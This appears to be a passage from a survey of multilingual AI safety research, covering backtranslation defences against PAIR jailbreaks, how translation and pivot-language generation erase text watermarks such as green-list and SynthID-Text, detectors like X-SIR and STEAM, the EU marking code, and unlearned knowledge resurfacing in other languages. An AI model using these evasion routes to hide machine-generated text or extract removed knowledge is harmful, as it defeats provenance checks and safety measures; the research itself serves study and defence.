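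*A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) lists mixed-language messages and dialects among the inputs whose meaning is most likely to change in translation. It also notes that translation can add toxic content as well as hide it. A multilingual classifier can screen mixed-language messages without translating them. On a test of harmful prompts that mix languages, the larger CREST model had an F1 of 92.5 and PolyGuard 90.6, compared with 76.9 for Llama Guard 3 and 53.1 for DuoGuard.

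Translation also takes longer than classification, because a translator has to write out the whole text, while a classifier can return its verdict in a few tokens. In the test by Jiang and colleagues, a small GPT-4o model needed more than a second to label a long prompt, and it would need longer to translate one. Screening answers adds another delay, because chatbots usually display text as they write it, and a translator needs at least a complete phrase before it can start. One version of Qwen3Guard avoids this wait by judging each token as the model produces it.

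*English as Defense Proxy* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) also relies on English, but it works inside the model. Jiang and colleagues describe it as a way to transfer safety knowledge from a high-resource language to others, and they group it with methods that fine-tune the model on harmful requests and refusals. The approach makes sense if languages share a refusal mechanism that translated requests fail to trigger. It would help less where the model barely understands the request. A company that uses another developer's model may also be unable to fine-tune it.

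### Backtranslation without a second language

*Defending LLMs against Jailbreaking Attacks via Backtranslation* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2024) presents a defence against jailbreak prompts that disguise a harmful request in English. The defence works backwards from the model's answer to the request that could have produced it. Despite its name, it does not translate text into a second language and back. Wang and Shi's group is different from those behind XSafety and PolyRefuse.

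The model first responds to the prompt as usual. If it refuses, the process ends. Otherwise, a second model reads only the answer and guesses the request behind it, choosing the most harmful guess if there are several. The system then gives the guessed request to the original model. If the model refuses, the system sends the user a standard refusal instead of the first answer. Otherwise, the user receives the first answer unchanged.

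The attacker controls the prompt but has less control over the answer, which tends to state the harmful subject plainly. The system's guess at the real request can be wrong, so the system checks how probable the first answer would be given that guess. If the answer's average log-probability per token is below −2, the system ignores the guess.

The test of the defence used 50 AdvBench requests and PAIR, an attack in which one model keeps rewriting a prompt until the target model complies. All three target models date from 2023.

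| Attacks that failed | No defence | Backtranslation | Backtranslation, with the attack adapted to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 36% | 88% | 76% |
| Llama 2 13B | 64% | 98% | 94% |
| Vicuna 13B | 8% | 94% | 56% |

The grading favoured the defences, because an attack counted as successful only if the answer scored 10 out of 10 for harmfulness. Backtranslation still did much better than paraphrasing the prompt when the attack adapted to the defence. Paraphrasing stopped only 4% of the adapted attacks on Vicuna.

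Backtranslation increased the time needed to answer ordinary questions from 42 to 87 seconds in the tested setup. Stopping the second answer after 20 tokens, which is usually enough to recognise a refusal, reduced this to 50 seconds. The quality of Vicuna's answers fell from 6.80 to 6.34 out of 10, mostly because the system refused some harmless requests after guessing the original prompt incorrectly.

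The defence assumes that the model refuses a harmful request once the disguise is gone. But a translated request has no disguise, and the model answers it anyway. If the second model reads a Zulu answer and writes its guess at the request in Zulu, the original model may well answer again. The defence could work if the guess were always in English, but then the second model would have to understand the Zulu answer well enough to recover the request. Wang and colleagues did not test translated requests, though they warn that the second model may be unable to handle answers written in a cipher.

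## How translation removes a text watermark

Even a perfect translation can make a text watermark undetectable, because it replaces the tokens that the detector counts. The detector does not use the text's meaning, whereas a safety classifier has to recognise that meaning in translation.

### Counting green tokens

John Kirchenbauer and colleagues introduced the green-list watermark in 2023. The software computes a seed from the preceding tokens and a secret key, then uses it to place a random share γ of the vocabulary on a green list. It adds a constant δ to the model's score for every green token before converting the scores into probabilities, which makes the model more likely to choose green tokens.

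With δ at 2, a common setting, the bias multiplies the odds of a green token by e² ≈ 7.4. This raises a 50% probability of a green token to 88%. If one red token has a probability of 99% and green tokens share the other 1%, the probability of a green token rises only to 7%. The watermark is therefore strongest where the model has several good words to choose from.

A detector with the key needs neither the model nor the prompt. It recomputes the lists for each position in the text, counts the green tokens and calculates

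z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

where G is the number of green tokens and T is the length of the text. The numerator is the excess of green tokens over the number expected by chance, and the denominator is the standard deviation of the chance count.

In a text of 200 tokens with γ = 0.5, chance alone would produce about 100 green tokens, with a standard deviation of 7.07. If the watermarked text has 140, z is 40 / 7.07 ≈ 5.66, well above a common threshold of 4. If each token were an independent coin toss, about 3 in 100,000 unwatermarked texts would pass that threshold.

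Suppose a translation of the text also has 200 tokens, 102 of them green. Then z is 2 / 7.07 ≈ 0.28, which is well within the range of chance. For a given share of green tokens, z grows with the square root of the length. At this share of green tokens, 51%, a text would need about 40,000 tokens to reach the threshold.

### Why the evidence disappears

Suppose the model wrote "the old house", and "house" was on the green list seeded by "old". A French translation has "maison", and the detector computes its green list from the French word before it. "Maison" is on that list with probability γ, like any other word. The translation keeps the meaning of the phrase, but whether each word is green is now random.

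He and colleagues identify two conditions a watermark would have to meet to survive translation. Words with the same meaning must be on the same list, and preceding texts with the same meaning must produce the same split of the vocabulary. The green-list method meets neither condition, because it assigns tokens to lists at random, using a seed that depends on the exact preceding tokens.

Round-trip translation removes the watermark less thoroughly, since many of the original English words return. But a returning word counts as evidence of the watermark only if the tokens that seeded its green list return too. Suppose each token has a 60% chance of returning unchanged, independently of the others, and 140 of the original 200 tokens were green.

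| What determines the green list (invented example) | Share of the evidence that returns | Expected z |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed list for the whole text | 60% | 3.39 |
| The preceding token | 36% | 2.04 |
| All four preceding tokens | 8% | 0.44 |

In practice, words that come back unchanged tend to be next to each other, so more of the evidence survives than this calculation suggests. The three designs would still rank in the same order.

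Generating a text in a pivot language and then translating it into English removes more of the watermark than a round trip does. Both methods can end with an English text, but in the first the watermark is in the pivot-language tokens, and translation replaces nearly all of them. The effect on detection is the same as that of one-way translation.

### The founding study

He et al. had two models, Baichuan-7B and Llama 2 7B, write 200-token answers to 500 English prompts. They watermarked the answers with the green-list method and two others: Unbiased Watermark, which leaves the model's word probabilities unchanged on average, and SIR, which derives its lists from the meaning of the preceding text instead of the exact tokens. GPT-3.5 then translated the answers into Chinese, Japanese, French and German.

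The correlation between a text's watermark score before and after translation was below 0.3 in 23 of the 24 combinations of model, watermark and language. A low correlation alone doesn't prove that translation removes watermarks. If every score fell from about 6 to about 5 with some random scatter, the correlation could be near zero and the detector would still flag every text.

The average size of the change is better evidence. It ranged from 84% to 98% of the original score, depending on the model and watermark. The fall from 5.66 to 0.28 is a change of 95%. None of the watermarks survived consistently better in French and German than in Chinese and Japanese, although French and German are much closer to English.

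He and colleagues tested generation in a pivot language only on Baichuan-7B, with Chinese as the pivot. The model summarised news articles and answered questions, with 500 prompts for each task. The detector's AUC was 0.61 for the green-list method, 0.54 for Unbiased Watermark and 0.67 for SIR. Paraphrasing the English answers or translating them into another language and back weakened detection less, which the researchers attribute to short sequences of words that survive rewriting within one language.

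The pivot attack did little harm to text quality. With the green-list watermark, the summaries' word overlap with reference summaries rose from 14.2 to 19.0 on a standard score, while the score for question answering fell from 19.0 to 18.2. The researchers suspect that Baichuan writes better in Chinese than in English. A model without that strength might produce worse text under this attack.

### Users who only want a translation

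Someone can remove a watermark without knowing it exists. *Uncovering the Hidden Threat of Text Watermarking from Users with Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (Al Ghanim, Xue and colleagues, 2025) describes ordinary users who ask a chatbot for a text in one language, translate it into another and edit the result. Earlier tests had mostly covered translation into another language and back, which people rarely do except to disguise a text.

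The researchers tested four watermarks on texts in English, Arabic, Chinese and Indonesian. After one-way translation, the lowest AUC was 0.55 for the green-list method and 0.57 for Unigram, a variant that uses one fixed green list for every text. Paraphrasing the translation did not further weaken the watermarks based on exact tokens, presumably because there was little left to remove. Even X-SIR, which He and colleagues had designed to survive translation, was vulnerable.

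The experiment used simulated users, so it doesn't show how often people remove watermarks by accident. But it does make a missing watermark hard to interpret. A student who drafts an essay with a chatbot in English and translates it into Arabic before submitting it would evade a detector, perhaps without intending to, while a classmate who drafts and submits in English would be caught.

### Round trips with different results

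One-way translation almost erases the standard green-list watermark, but the measured effect of translating text into another language and back varies widely. Guo, Smith and Uchendu (2025), in *Signature vs. Substance*, found that translating into French and back reduced detection nearly to chance and weakened the watermark far more than paraphrasing did. *Distilling the Thought, Watermarking the Answer* (2026) reports that, for a much larger model, paraphrasing weakened the watermark more than round-trip translation did.

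| AUC of the green-list watermark | Unaltered | After a round trip | After paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues, OPT 1.3B | 0.95 | 0.52 | 0.80 |
| *Distilling the Thought, Watermarking the Answer*, DeepSeek-R1 32B | 0.99 | 0.81 | 0.71 |

The experiments used different models and rewriting methods, so neither ranking holds in general. Even within Guo and colleagues' study, paraphrasing weakened the SIR watermark slightly more than round-trip translation did (AUC of 0.64 versus 0.67).

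Translation quality may explain some of the variation. Han, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness Assessment and Enhancement of Text Watermarking for Google's SynthID*, translated texts carrying their own watermark, SynGuard, through five pivot languages. The detector identified 68% to 83% of the texts translated with a small open model. With Google Translate, it identified 90% to 93%, with false positive rates of at most 7%. A better translator probably returns a text closer to the original wording, which preserves more of the watermark, so some of the damage attributed to translation may come from mistranslation.

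The design of the watermark matters at least as much. *Watermark under Fire* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compared ten watermarks after text was translated into French and back. At a 1% false positive rate, detection of the standard green-list watermark fell from 99.3% to 22.2%, while detection of Unigram fell from 99.3% to 92.1%. Unigram uses a fixed list, so green words that survive the round trip still count, whatever comes before them. Unigram did so badly in the one-way translations of Al Ghanim and colleagues because the original words never came back.

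A fixed list can also raise the false positive rate. With the threshold at 4, Al Ghanim and colleagues' detector wrongly flagged 12.4% of unwatermarked Chinese texts for Unigram, compared with 0.2% for the standard green-list method. The theoretical rate of three in 100,000 therefore doesn't predict how often such a detector is wrong. Common words on the green list probably raise the count in every text that contains them.

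Some newer watermarks remain largely detectable after round-trip translation. *DenMark* (2026) presents a meaning-based watermark for diffusion language models, which refine a whole text in several passes instead of writing it token by token. On one such model, the detector still caught about 95% of watermarked texts, at a 1% false positive rate, after GPT-4o-mini translated them into Chinese and back.

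### Google's SynthID-Text

SynthID-Text, from Google DeepMind, is the best-known watermark in commercial use, and Google has built it into its Gemini models. The software draws several candidate tokens from the model's own probabilities and holds a tournament between them, instead of favouring a green list. Secret functions, seeded by the preceding text, give each candidate values of 0 or 1, and candidates with higher values tend to win. With one function and two different candidates, the winner has a value of 1 unless both have 0, which raises the chance of a 1 from one in two to three in four.

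The detector averages these values over the whole text. The average should be about 0.5 for unwatermarked text and somewhat higher for watermarked text. Translation removes this signal the same way it removes a green-list signal, by replacing both the chosen tokens and the text that seeded the functions.

Yet published results for round-trip translation seem to contradict one another. Liang and colleagues found that detection fell from 99.8% to 23.2%, almost the same as for the green-list watermark. Of 14 attack settings, only inserting the watermarked text into nine times as much human writing did more damage. In *Vaporizer* (Ng, Ngo and Chattopadhyay, 2026), translation was among the weakest attacks, with a success rate of 2% to 3%. Han and colleagues, who also tested SynthID-Text itself, ranked translation as the most damaging of four attacks.

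| Test of SynthID-Text | Translator | Result after a round trip |
|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues | SeamlessM4T v2 | 23.2% detected at 1% false positives |
| Han and colleagues | NLLB-200, small version | 67.5% to 76% detected at 3% to 22.5% false positives |
| Ng and colleagues | MarianMT | 2% to 3% of texts scored below 0.5 |

### What the 2% measures

Ng and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the text's score fell below 0.5. But their unwatermarked texts had a median score of exactly 0.5, so a detector with that threshold would flag about half of all unwatermarked text and be unusable. The criterion also hides most of an attack's effect, because even if translation removed every trace of the watermark, only about half of the texts would count as successes.

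The average scores show much more damage. Watermarked texts averaged 0.563 before round-trip translation and 0.526 to 0.530 after it, while unwatermarked texts averaged 0.501. Translation therefore removed 53% to 60% of the difference between watermarked and unwatermarked text.

If the scores follow a bell curve, the published averages and standard deviations also allow a rough estimate of the detection rate at a 1% false positive rate. The score threshold would be about 0.522.

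| SynthID-Text in Ng and colleagues' test | Average score | Scored below 0.5 | Estimated detection at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.563 | – | 99% |
| Paraphrase by BART | 0.544 | 3% | 83% |
| Paraphrase by Pegasus | 0.538 | 14% | 66% |
| Round trip, three pivot languages | 0.526 to 0.530 | 2% to 3% | 62% to 69% |
| Replacing words with synonyms | 0.510 | 11% | 9% |

By this estimate, a round trip was about as damaging as the Pegasus paraphrases, which Ng and colleagues rank as far more effective. The Pegasus scores varied widely, so more of them fell below 0.5 even though their average was higher. Synonym replacement was still much more damaging than translation, but it also increased the number of grammatical errors more than tenfold, while translation left that number roughly unchanged.

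Most of the apparent contradiction therefore comes from the choice of measure. Liang and colleagues report how many texts a strict detector still caught, while Ng and colleagues report how many fell below the midpoint of ordinary writing. A real gap remains between 23% and the estimate of 62% to 69%. It could be because the two groups used different translators or different kinds of text, but neither study isolates the cause.

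Han and colleagues' results are closer to the higher estimate. After round-trip translation through the pivot language that produced the fewest false positives, their detector caught 71.5% of watermarked texts with a 3% false positive rate. For the other three pivot languages, false positive rates ranged from 11% to 22.5%, far too high to justify accusing anyone of using a chatbot. The researchers chose each threshold to maximize the F1 score on the test texts, so a detector with a threshold fixed in advance would probably do worse.

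A detector's settings can affect whether it identifies a watermark even in unaltered text. Tamim and Khan (2026), in *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness*, used an open-source version of SynthID-Text that returned "uncertain" for any score within 0.03 of 0.5. It failed to identify 24 of 30 unaltered watermarked texts. Ng and colleagues measured average scores of 0.526 to 0.530 after translation and treated such texts as still watermarked, but Tamim and Khan's detector would have returned "uncertain" for those scores.

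All of these tests ran SynthID-Text on openly available models. *Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance* (2025) explains that Gemini gives outsiders only a yes-or-no classification, without the underlying score. Independent researchers therefore can't measure how far translation weakens the watermark in Gemini itself.

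## Detecting a watermark after translation

A developer can design a watermark so that translated words carry the same signal as the originals, or a detector can translate a suspect text back before checking for the signal. Both approaches recover part of the signal that translation removes, but they still miss many watermarked texts when the false positive rate is low.

### Clusters of words with the same meaning

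X-SIR, which He and colleagues built on SIR, is designed to meet both of their conditions for surviving translation. When SIR uses a multilingual model to represent the meaning of the preceding text, it already produces similar lists of green and red words after "the old" and its French equivalent. But it treats "house" and "maison" as unrelated words, so one may be green where the other is red.

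X-SIR sorts the vocabulary into clusters before the model writes anything. It links two tokens whenever a bilingual dictionary lists them as translations of each other, and all tokens connected by these links form one cluster. The watermark then raises or lowers the scores of a whole cluster at once. If the model chooses "house" because its cluster is green, and a translator replaces it with "maison", the detector still counts a green word.

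The original test used Baichuan-7B and a dictionary of English, Chinese, Japanese, French and German. The researchers translated English answers into Chinese or Japanese, and also tried their pivot-language attack. X-SIR's AUC averaged 0.221 higher than SIR's, and its true positive rate was 44.8 percentage points higher. The clusters did little harm to the text. Word overlap with reference answers rose from 13.3 to 15.7 for summaries and fell from 17.0 to 16.8 for question answering.

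Those averages leave out German and French, where X-SIR did not reduce the average loss of watermark strength. He and colleagues attribute this to Baichuan's vocabulary, which covers Chinese and Japanese better. They also note that the dictionary contains only whole words, so tokens that are word fragments belong to no cluster.

### Too few whole words

That restriction matters most in languages whose words the tokenizer usually splits. In *Is Multilingual LLM Watermarking Truly Multilingual?*, Mohamed and Gubri (2025) extended the dictionary to 17 languages besides English and translated watermarked English texts into each of them. They also built X-KGW, which adds the same kind of clusters to the green-list watermark. The table shows averages for Aya-23 8B, an open multilingual model.

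| After one-way translation | High-resource | Medium-resource | Low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC, green-list watermark | 0.732 | 0.694 | 0.673 |
| AUC, X-SIR | 0.786 | 0.721 | 0.689 |
| AUC, X-KGW | 0.792 | 0.753 | 0.739 |
| Detected at 1% false positives, green-list watermark | 22.6% | 18.7% | 15.2% |
| Detected at 1% false positives, X-SIR | 15.8% | 12.6% | 10.9% |
| Detected at 1% false positives, X-KGW | 31.1% | 26.0% | 22.4% |

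X-SIR did worst in Tamil, with an AUC of 0.560 and a detection rate of 4.9%. The researchers grouped languages by the dictionaries available for them, not by their share of Common Crawl, so the low-resource group includes Ukrainian and Vietnamese.

Mohamed and Gubri blame the tokenizers, which have few whole-word tokens for languages with little text. If the tokenizer cuts the Tamil word for "house" into three pieces, the dictionary has no single token to link to "house". In Hebrew, only 0.13% of dictionary words were whole tokens. Across three models, languages with more whole-word tokens tended to have higher AUCs. A longer dictionary would not help, because the missing words are not in the model's vocabulary.

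This explanation is plausible but accounts for only part of the results. The ordinary green-list watermark has no clusters, yet it was also weaker in low-resource languages than in high-resource ones. A shortage of whole words should have reduced X-KGW's lead over the ordinary watermark in the low-resource group, but the lead was about as large there (0.066) as in the high-resource group (0.060). X-KGW also seeds each green list from only one preceding token, and that change may account for some of its lead.

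The dictionary may contribute little even in well-supported languages. In another experiment, the researchers compared X-SIR's results for a language with and without that language in the original five-language dictionary. Including the language raised the AUC by an average of 0.01 with Aya and lowered it by 0.03 with Llama 3.2 1B.

### Translating the text back

Mohamed and Gubri's own method, STEAM, changes only the detector. Suppose a model writes a watermarked text in English and someone translates it into Bengali. Translating it back into English undoes some of the damage to the watermark, but whoever runs the detector may not know that the text was originally in English.

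STEAM therefore searches among 133 candidate languages:

1. The software picks three languages at random and translates the suspect text into each.
2. It runs the usual watermark detector on each translation and records the z-score.
3. It fits a statistical model, called a Gaussian process, to the scores. Each language has 131 numbers that describe its grammar and sounds. The model uses them to predict the score for every untried language, along with the uncertainty of that prediction.
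4. It translates the text into the language with the largest expected improvement on the best score so far. This favours languages that resemble the high scorers, but also ones whose scores are still very uncertain.
5. It repeats this process until it has tried 20 languages, then keeps the highest z-score as its result.

This kind of guided trial and error is called Bayesian optimisation. If a translation into Dutch scores well and one into Thai does not, the search moves towards languages similar to Dutch and may reach English. A random choice of 20 of the 133 languages would include English only 15% of the time. An operator whose users mostly write in a few languages could try those first.

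With the green-list watermark on Aya, STEAM had an average AUC of 0.975 or 0.976 in all three language groups, so low-resource languages were no longer at a disadvantage. At a 1% false positive rate, it detected 57% of high-resource, 55% of medium-resource and 59% of low-resource translations, so it still missed more than two in five. Its large headline gains of 0.23 in AUC and 37 points in true positive rate are averages of its leads over X-SIR (0.25 and 44 points) and X-KGW (0.22 and 31 points).

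STEAM doesn't alter the generated text, so it can't reduce the text's quality, and it can find watermarks in texts already in circulation. If a translation service adds a language, STEAM can use it without changing the watermark. The expense comes from translating texts during detection. Google Translate was free in the experiments, but 20 translations of one text cost $0.06 with DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and $0.22 with Gemini 2.5 Flash. At DeepSeek's price, a platform that screened a million texts a day would spend $60,000 a day on translation.

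### False alarms from twenty tries

Keeping the best of 20 scores gives chance 20 opportunities to produce a false alarm. If each test had a 1% false positive rate and the tests were independent, the overall rate would be

1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18%

Translations of the same text are not fully independent, so the real figure would be lower, but it could still be far above 1%.

Mohamed and Gubri treat the highest z-score as the final test statistic, with no explicit correction for the number of tests. They appear to apply the 1% limit to that score. The threshold would then be the score that only 1% of unwatermarked texts exceed after the whole search. With 20 independent scores that follow a bell curve, the threshold would rise from 2.33 to 3.29.

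STEAM corrects for differences between languages, which would otherwise mislead its search. Under Llama 3's tokenizer, one fragment of a character made up 21.5% of all tokens in the paper's Tamil texts. Suppose this fragment always counts as green, and a quarter of the remaining tokens are green, the share expected by chance in this set-up. An unwatermarked text of 200 tokens would then have about 82 green tokens instead of 50, giving it a z-score of 5.3. Without the correction, STEAM would keep choosing Tamil because it looks for the highest score, and would flag human writing as watermarked.

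To prevent this, the researchers measured the usual share of green tokens, γ_ℓ, in 500 human-written texts for each candidate language. The score becomes

z_ℓ = (G − γ_ℓT) / √(Tγ_ℓ(1 − γ_ℓ))

where G is again the number of green tokens and T the length. In the Tamil example, γ_ℓ is about 0.41 and the false signal disappears. The operator has to repeat the measurement for every new watermark key, because a new key changes which tokens are green.

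*DenMark*, the watermark for diffusion language models, has a more explicit safeguard. Because rewriting moves the boundaries between units of text, its detector tries several unit sizes and keeps the one with the strongest evidence. It then multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of sizes tried, which is called the Bonferroni correction. If the best of 20 sizes had a p-value of 0.001, the corrected value would be 0.02, too high to pass a 1% limit. The correction works even when the tests are related, though it can make a detector stricter than necessary.

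STEAM's reported accuracy also depends on whether the unwatermarked texts went through the same search, which the paper doesn't state explicitly. They probably did, because some of STEAM's AUCs are well below what an unequal comparison would produce. The best of 20 random scores beats a single random score 20 times out of 21, so if only the watermarked texts were searched, the AUC would be about 0.95 even if no watermark signal remained. With Llama 3.2 1B, removing English, the original language, from the candidates left an AUC of only 0.67 for texts translated into Arabic. The comparison is still worth checking because STEAM's average AUC on Aya was 0.967 after English was removed. The researchers explain that related languages are enough to recover the signal, which is surprising because a translation into a related language replaces most of the words that carried it.

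The results by length are also odd, because a watermark should be easier to find in a longer text. On Aya, at a 1% false positive rate, STEAM detected about 80% of the shortest third of texts but 33% of the longest third. One possible cause is a remaining error in γ_ℓ, which would push the scores of unwatermarked texts further from zero as the texts get longer and so require a higher threshold.

### Adaptive attacks and other translators

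An attacker who knows about STEAM might translate the text a second time so that translating back recovers less of the original wording. When Mohamed and Gubri tested this, the average AUC fell from about 0.975 to 0.884, and the lowest was 0.833.

After a second translation, STEAM detected an average of 28% of the texts at a 1% false positive rate, half its rate after a single translation. Detection ranged from 16% to 40%, depending on the languages. The researchers nevertheless describe STEAM as robust to this attack. They argue that a second translation also makes the text worse, which limits the attack, but they don't report how much worse.

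STEAM depends much less on which translator each side uses. Mohamed and Gubri tried all nine combinations of Google Translate, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and GPT-4o-mini for the attacker and the detector, with texts in German, Hindi and Hebrew. The average AUC ranged from 0.943 to 0.979, and using the same translator on both sides gave no consistent advantage. Because these are AUCs, the differences could be larger at a strict threshold. STEAM has no defence against paraphrasing, which they leave to other methods.

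Ganesan (2025), in *CLSA*, found that combining translation with summarisation reduced X-SIR's AUC to 0.53, close to chance.

### Degrees of similarity instead of clusters

X-SIR's clusters are all or nothing, because two words either share a cluster or have unrelated signals. *Robust Text Watermarking for Large Language Models via Dual Semantic Embeddings* presents a 2026 watermark, DEW, that uses degrees of similarity instead. One model turns the preceding text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the language model supplies a similar list for each possible next token. Software scrambles both lists with secret matrices and measures the cosine similarity between them. It then adds a bias to the token's score:

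b = λ · tanh(c√n · cos θ)

Here cos θ is the similarity, n is the length of the scrambled lists and c is a constant. The tanh function levels off for large inputs, so the bias stays between −λ and λ.

In the main experiments, n was 3,072 and c was 0.5. With λ at 2.5, a token with a similarity of 0.03 gets a bias of 1.70. If translation replaces it with a word whose similarity is 0.02, the detector still finds a signal of 1.26, so a rough equivalent keeps part of the evidence. The preceding text also changes in translation, but its list should stay similar if the model that produces the list works well in both languages.

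The DEW researchers tested one-way translation. They generated 200-token English texts with Llama 3.2 3B and had GPT-4o-mini translate them into German and French.

| Detected after one-way translation, nominal 1% false positives | German | French |
|---|---|---|
| DEW, stronger setting | 52.1% | 29.9% |
| X-SIR | 29.3% | 21.3% |
| SIR | 21.1% | 18.0% |
| Green-list watermark | 2.7% | 1.9% |
| SynthID-Text | 2.3% | 2.5% |

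DEW did best, but it still missed the watermark in about half of the German texts and 70% of the French ones. The stronger setting also lowered quality. When a judge model compared watermarked and unwatermarked texts, the unwatermarked version's share of wins was 10.8 percentage points higher for DEW and 20.2 points higher for X-SIR.

X-SIR detected far more German texts than the green-list watermark did in this test, but fewer in Mohamed and Gubri's test with Aya (16.3% versus 22.4%). The two studies used different models and settings, so it is unclear how much X-SIR helps at a strict threshold.

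DEW's developers caution that they set the thresholds on unwatermarked English text and that translation may shift the scores of unwatermarked text as well. The false positive rate in German or French could therefore be higher or lower than 1%. *Auditing Cross-Lingual Fairness in Language Model Watermarking* (2026), a wider audit, supports this concern, reporting large differences in detection between languages, mostly along language-family lines. Results in German and French are also weak evidence of how DEW would perform in languages such as Tamil, where it would have to work with fragments of words.

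### Round trips as a test

Other results from 2026 look stronger but come from an easier test. DenMark's detection rate of about 95% was measured on text translated into Chinese and back. Its watermark is in the meaning of whole passages rather than in individual words, which gives it a better chance of surviving one-way translation, but a round trip doesn't test that. The method is also slow, taking 0.64 seconds per token, compared with 0.05 seconds without a watermark.

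*ChainMark* (2026) tests its watermark on text translated into French, German, Russian or Chinese and back. The watermark restricts which groups of tokens may follow one another, so detection relies on pairs of neighbouring tokens. If a share δ of the tokens changes, a pair survives intact with probability of roughly (1 − δ)². The paper predicts that at least this fraction of the z-score will remain, so the score should not halve until about 29% of the tokens have changed. The measured scores were at or above the prediction, but a round trip through Chinese left one version with only 23% to 27% of its original z-score.

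Ordinary watermarks can also pass round-trip translation tests. In *Linguistic Holonomy and Statistical Watermarks* (2026), watermarked passages went through one, two or three pivot languages before returning to English. The detector still found 464 of 540 with a z-score above 4, including 126 of the 180 with a green-list watermark. Some earlier round trips weakened watermarks much more, so the translator and the text matter. Surviving a round trip also doesn't show that a watermark would survive one-way translation. Of the three watermarks introduced in 2026, only DEW has a reported one-way result here, and it is much lower than DenMark's round-trip figure.

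### The European code of practice

The EU's AI Act requires providers of generative AI to mark their output in a machine-readable way. The marking must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, as far as technically feasible. According to the European Commission, the requirement has applied since 2 August 2026, but systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), published in June, gives providers a way to show that they comply. Independent experts drafted it, and signing is voluntary. About 190 organisations had signed by the end of July.

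The code generally requires two layers of marking, but it allows a watermark alone for plain text, which cannot carry metadata. Signatories must watermark free-form text longer than 200 tokens, although the code allows for less reliable detection than in very long text. To compensate, they may restrict the detector to verified experts. Experiments by He and colleagues and by DEW's developers used texts of about this length, and most of the watermarks they tested became very hard to detect after one-way translation.

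It is less clear whether the code expects a text watermark to survive translation into another language. The code has a separate measure on robustness, and a summary by the law firm PLMJ lists "translation" among the conditions that a marking must withstand. But the word appears between rotation and the blurring of faces, so it could mean shifting an image to one side. The summary alone does not establish that watermarks must survive translation between languages.

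If the duty does cover languages, its effect will depend largely on how providers test for it. Until recognised benchmarks exist, signatories may rely on their own documented tests, which the authorities can review. A provider with a green-list watermark could report 70% detection after round-trip translation like that in *Linguistic Holonomy and Statistical Watermarks*, or under 3% after one-way translation into German or French, as in the DEW study. It could also argue that reliable detection after translation is not yet technically feasible. That argument would be weaker against a requirement that detectors search for the original language, which they can do without any change to the watermark.

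## Removed knowledge that returns in another language

Unlearning should remove knowledge from a model in every language, but the knowledge often comes back when the language changes. Watermarking has the opposite problem, because translation often removes a watermark that should survive it.

### How a cross-lingual test works

Most studies use TOFU, a collection of 200 invented authors with 20 questions and answers about each. Because the authors don't exist, researchers control what a model knows about them. They fine-tune a model on all the authors, make it unlearn some of them in one language, and then ask it about those authors in other languages. A reference model, trained only on the remaining authors, shows how a model that never learned the facts would answer.

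Ordinary training makes correct answers more probable, whereas gradient ascent, the crudest unlearning method, makes unwanted answers less probable. Gradient difference combines gradient ascent with ordinary training on facts that the model should keep. Negative preference optimization (NPO) also makes unwanted answers less probable, but its effect weakens as their probability falls below its level in the original model. RMU instead shifts the activations that the unwanted material produces in one of the model's layers.

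Skow, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning*, call each pairing of a question language with an answer language a route. For each route, they measure the access that remains after unlearning:

R = (p_U − p_O) / (p_FT − p_O)

Each p is the probability of the correct answer, adjusted for the answer's length. The subscripts stand for the unlearned model (U), the reference model (O) and the fine-tuned model before unlearning (FT). If these probabilities are 0.30, 0.10 and 0.90, R is 0.20 / 0.80, so 25% of the access remains.

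An unlearning method can appear to transfer well to other languages simply because it has badly damaged the model. To compare methods fairly, the researchers stop each one once it has removed about 95% of the model's access to the targeted knowledge in the language used for unlearning.

### The 174-language benchmark

The benchmark, released in September 2026, covers 174 combinations of language and script, 101 of which the researchers class as low-resource. They taught three small models the facts separately in each of 27 languages, then applied three methods to each of the 81 resulting models. SimNPO is a variant of NPO.

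| Average access removed | Original language | Question in another language | Question and answer in another language | Other languages with at least 90% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimNPO | 97.2% | 91.0% | 81.8% | 30.0% |
| Gradient difference | 99.7% | 96.4% | 110.5% | 71.1% |
| RMU | 100.2% | 91.1% | 63.5% | 18.0% |

Fewer than 20% of the alternative routes closed as fully as the original one. Gradient difference looks much better by the looser standard in the last column. But its average of 110.5% means it made correct answers less probable than they are in a model that never learned them, which may be a sign of wider damage.

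Averages across languages also hide the worst cases. With RMU, the language with the most remaining access to the removed knowledge retained 75% of its original access on average. A high-resource language can also be the worst case, as one was in 27 of the 70 RMU models that the researchers compared.

Unlearned knowledge can return even when only the script of a question changes. In one example, researchers made a model unlearn a fact using questions in romanised Hindi. The probability of the correct answer fell from 0.538 to under 0.001 for the romanised question, but only from 0.984 to 0.955 for the same question in the native script. Tests on 318 facts showed the same tendency. The effect of unlearning can therefore depend on the form of a question, as a classifier's output can.

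### Learning spreads further than unlearning

Teaching a model a fact in one language raised the probability of the correct answer in that language by an average of 0.82. The rise was 0.47 when only the question was in another language, and 0.09 when both the question and the answer were. Unlearning the fact in the original language then removed it less completely in these two cases than in the original language. Safety training similarly transfers between languages less readily than harmful training does.

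The languages that gained the most access tended to lose the most. When only the question changed language, the rank correlation between gain and loss was at least 0.86 for every model and method. Skow and colleagues acknowledge that part of this correlation is automatic, because both quantities include the fine-tuned model's score. A large loss can also leave more access than a small one. If the reference probability is 0.1, a fall from 0.6 to 0.2 leaves 20% of the gained access, while a fall from 0.2 to 0.1 leaves none.

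### Choosing which languages to unlearn in

The obvious remedy is to make the model unlearn the facts in every language it knows, but this requires translating every fact and can damage the model. Skow and colleagues tested this remedy on models that had learned the facts in six languages.

| Languages used for unlearning | Removed facts still disclosed in full | Gibberish answers |
|---|---|---|
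| English only | 55.3% | 3.1% |
| Best three of the six | 19.6% | 12.9% |
| All six | 13.7% | 16.9% |

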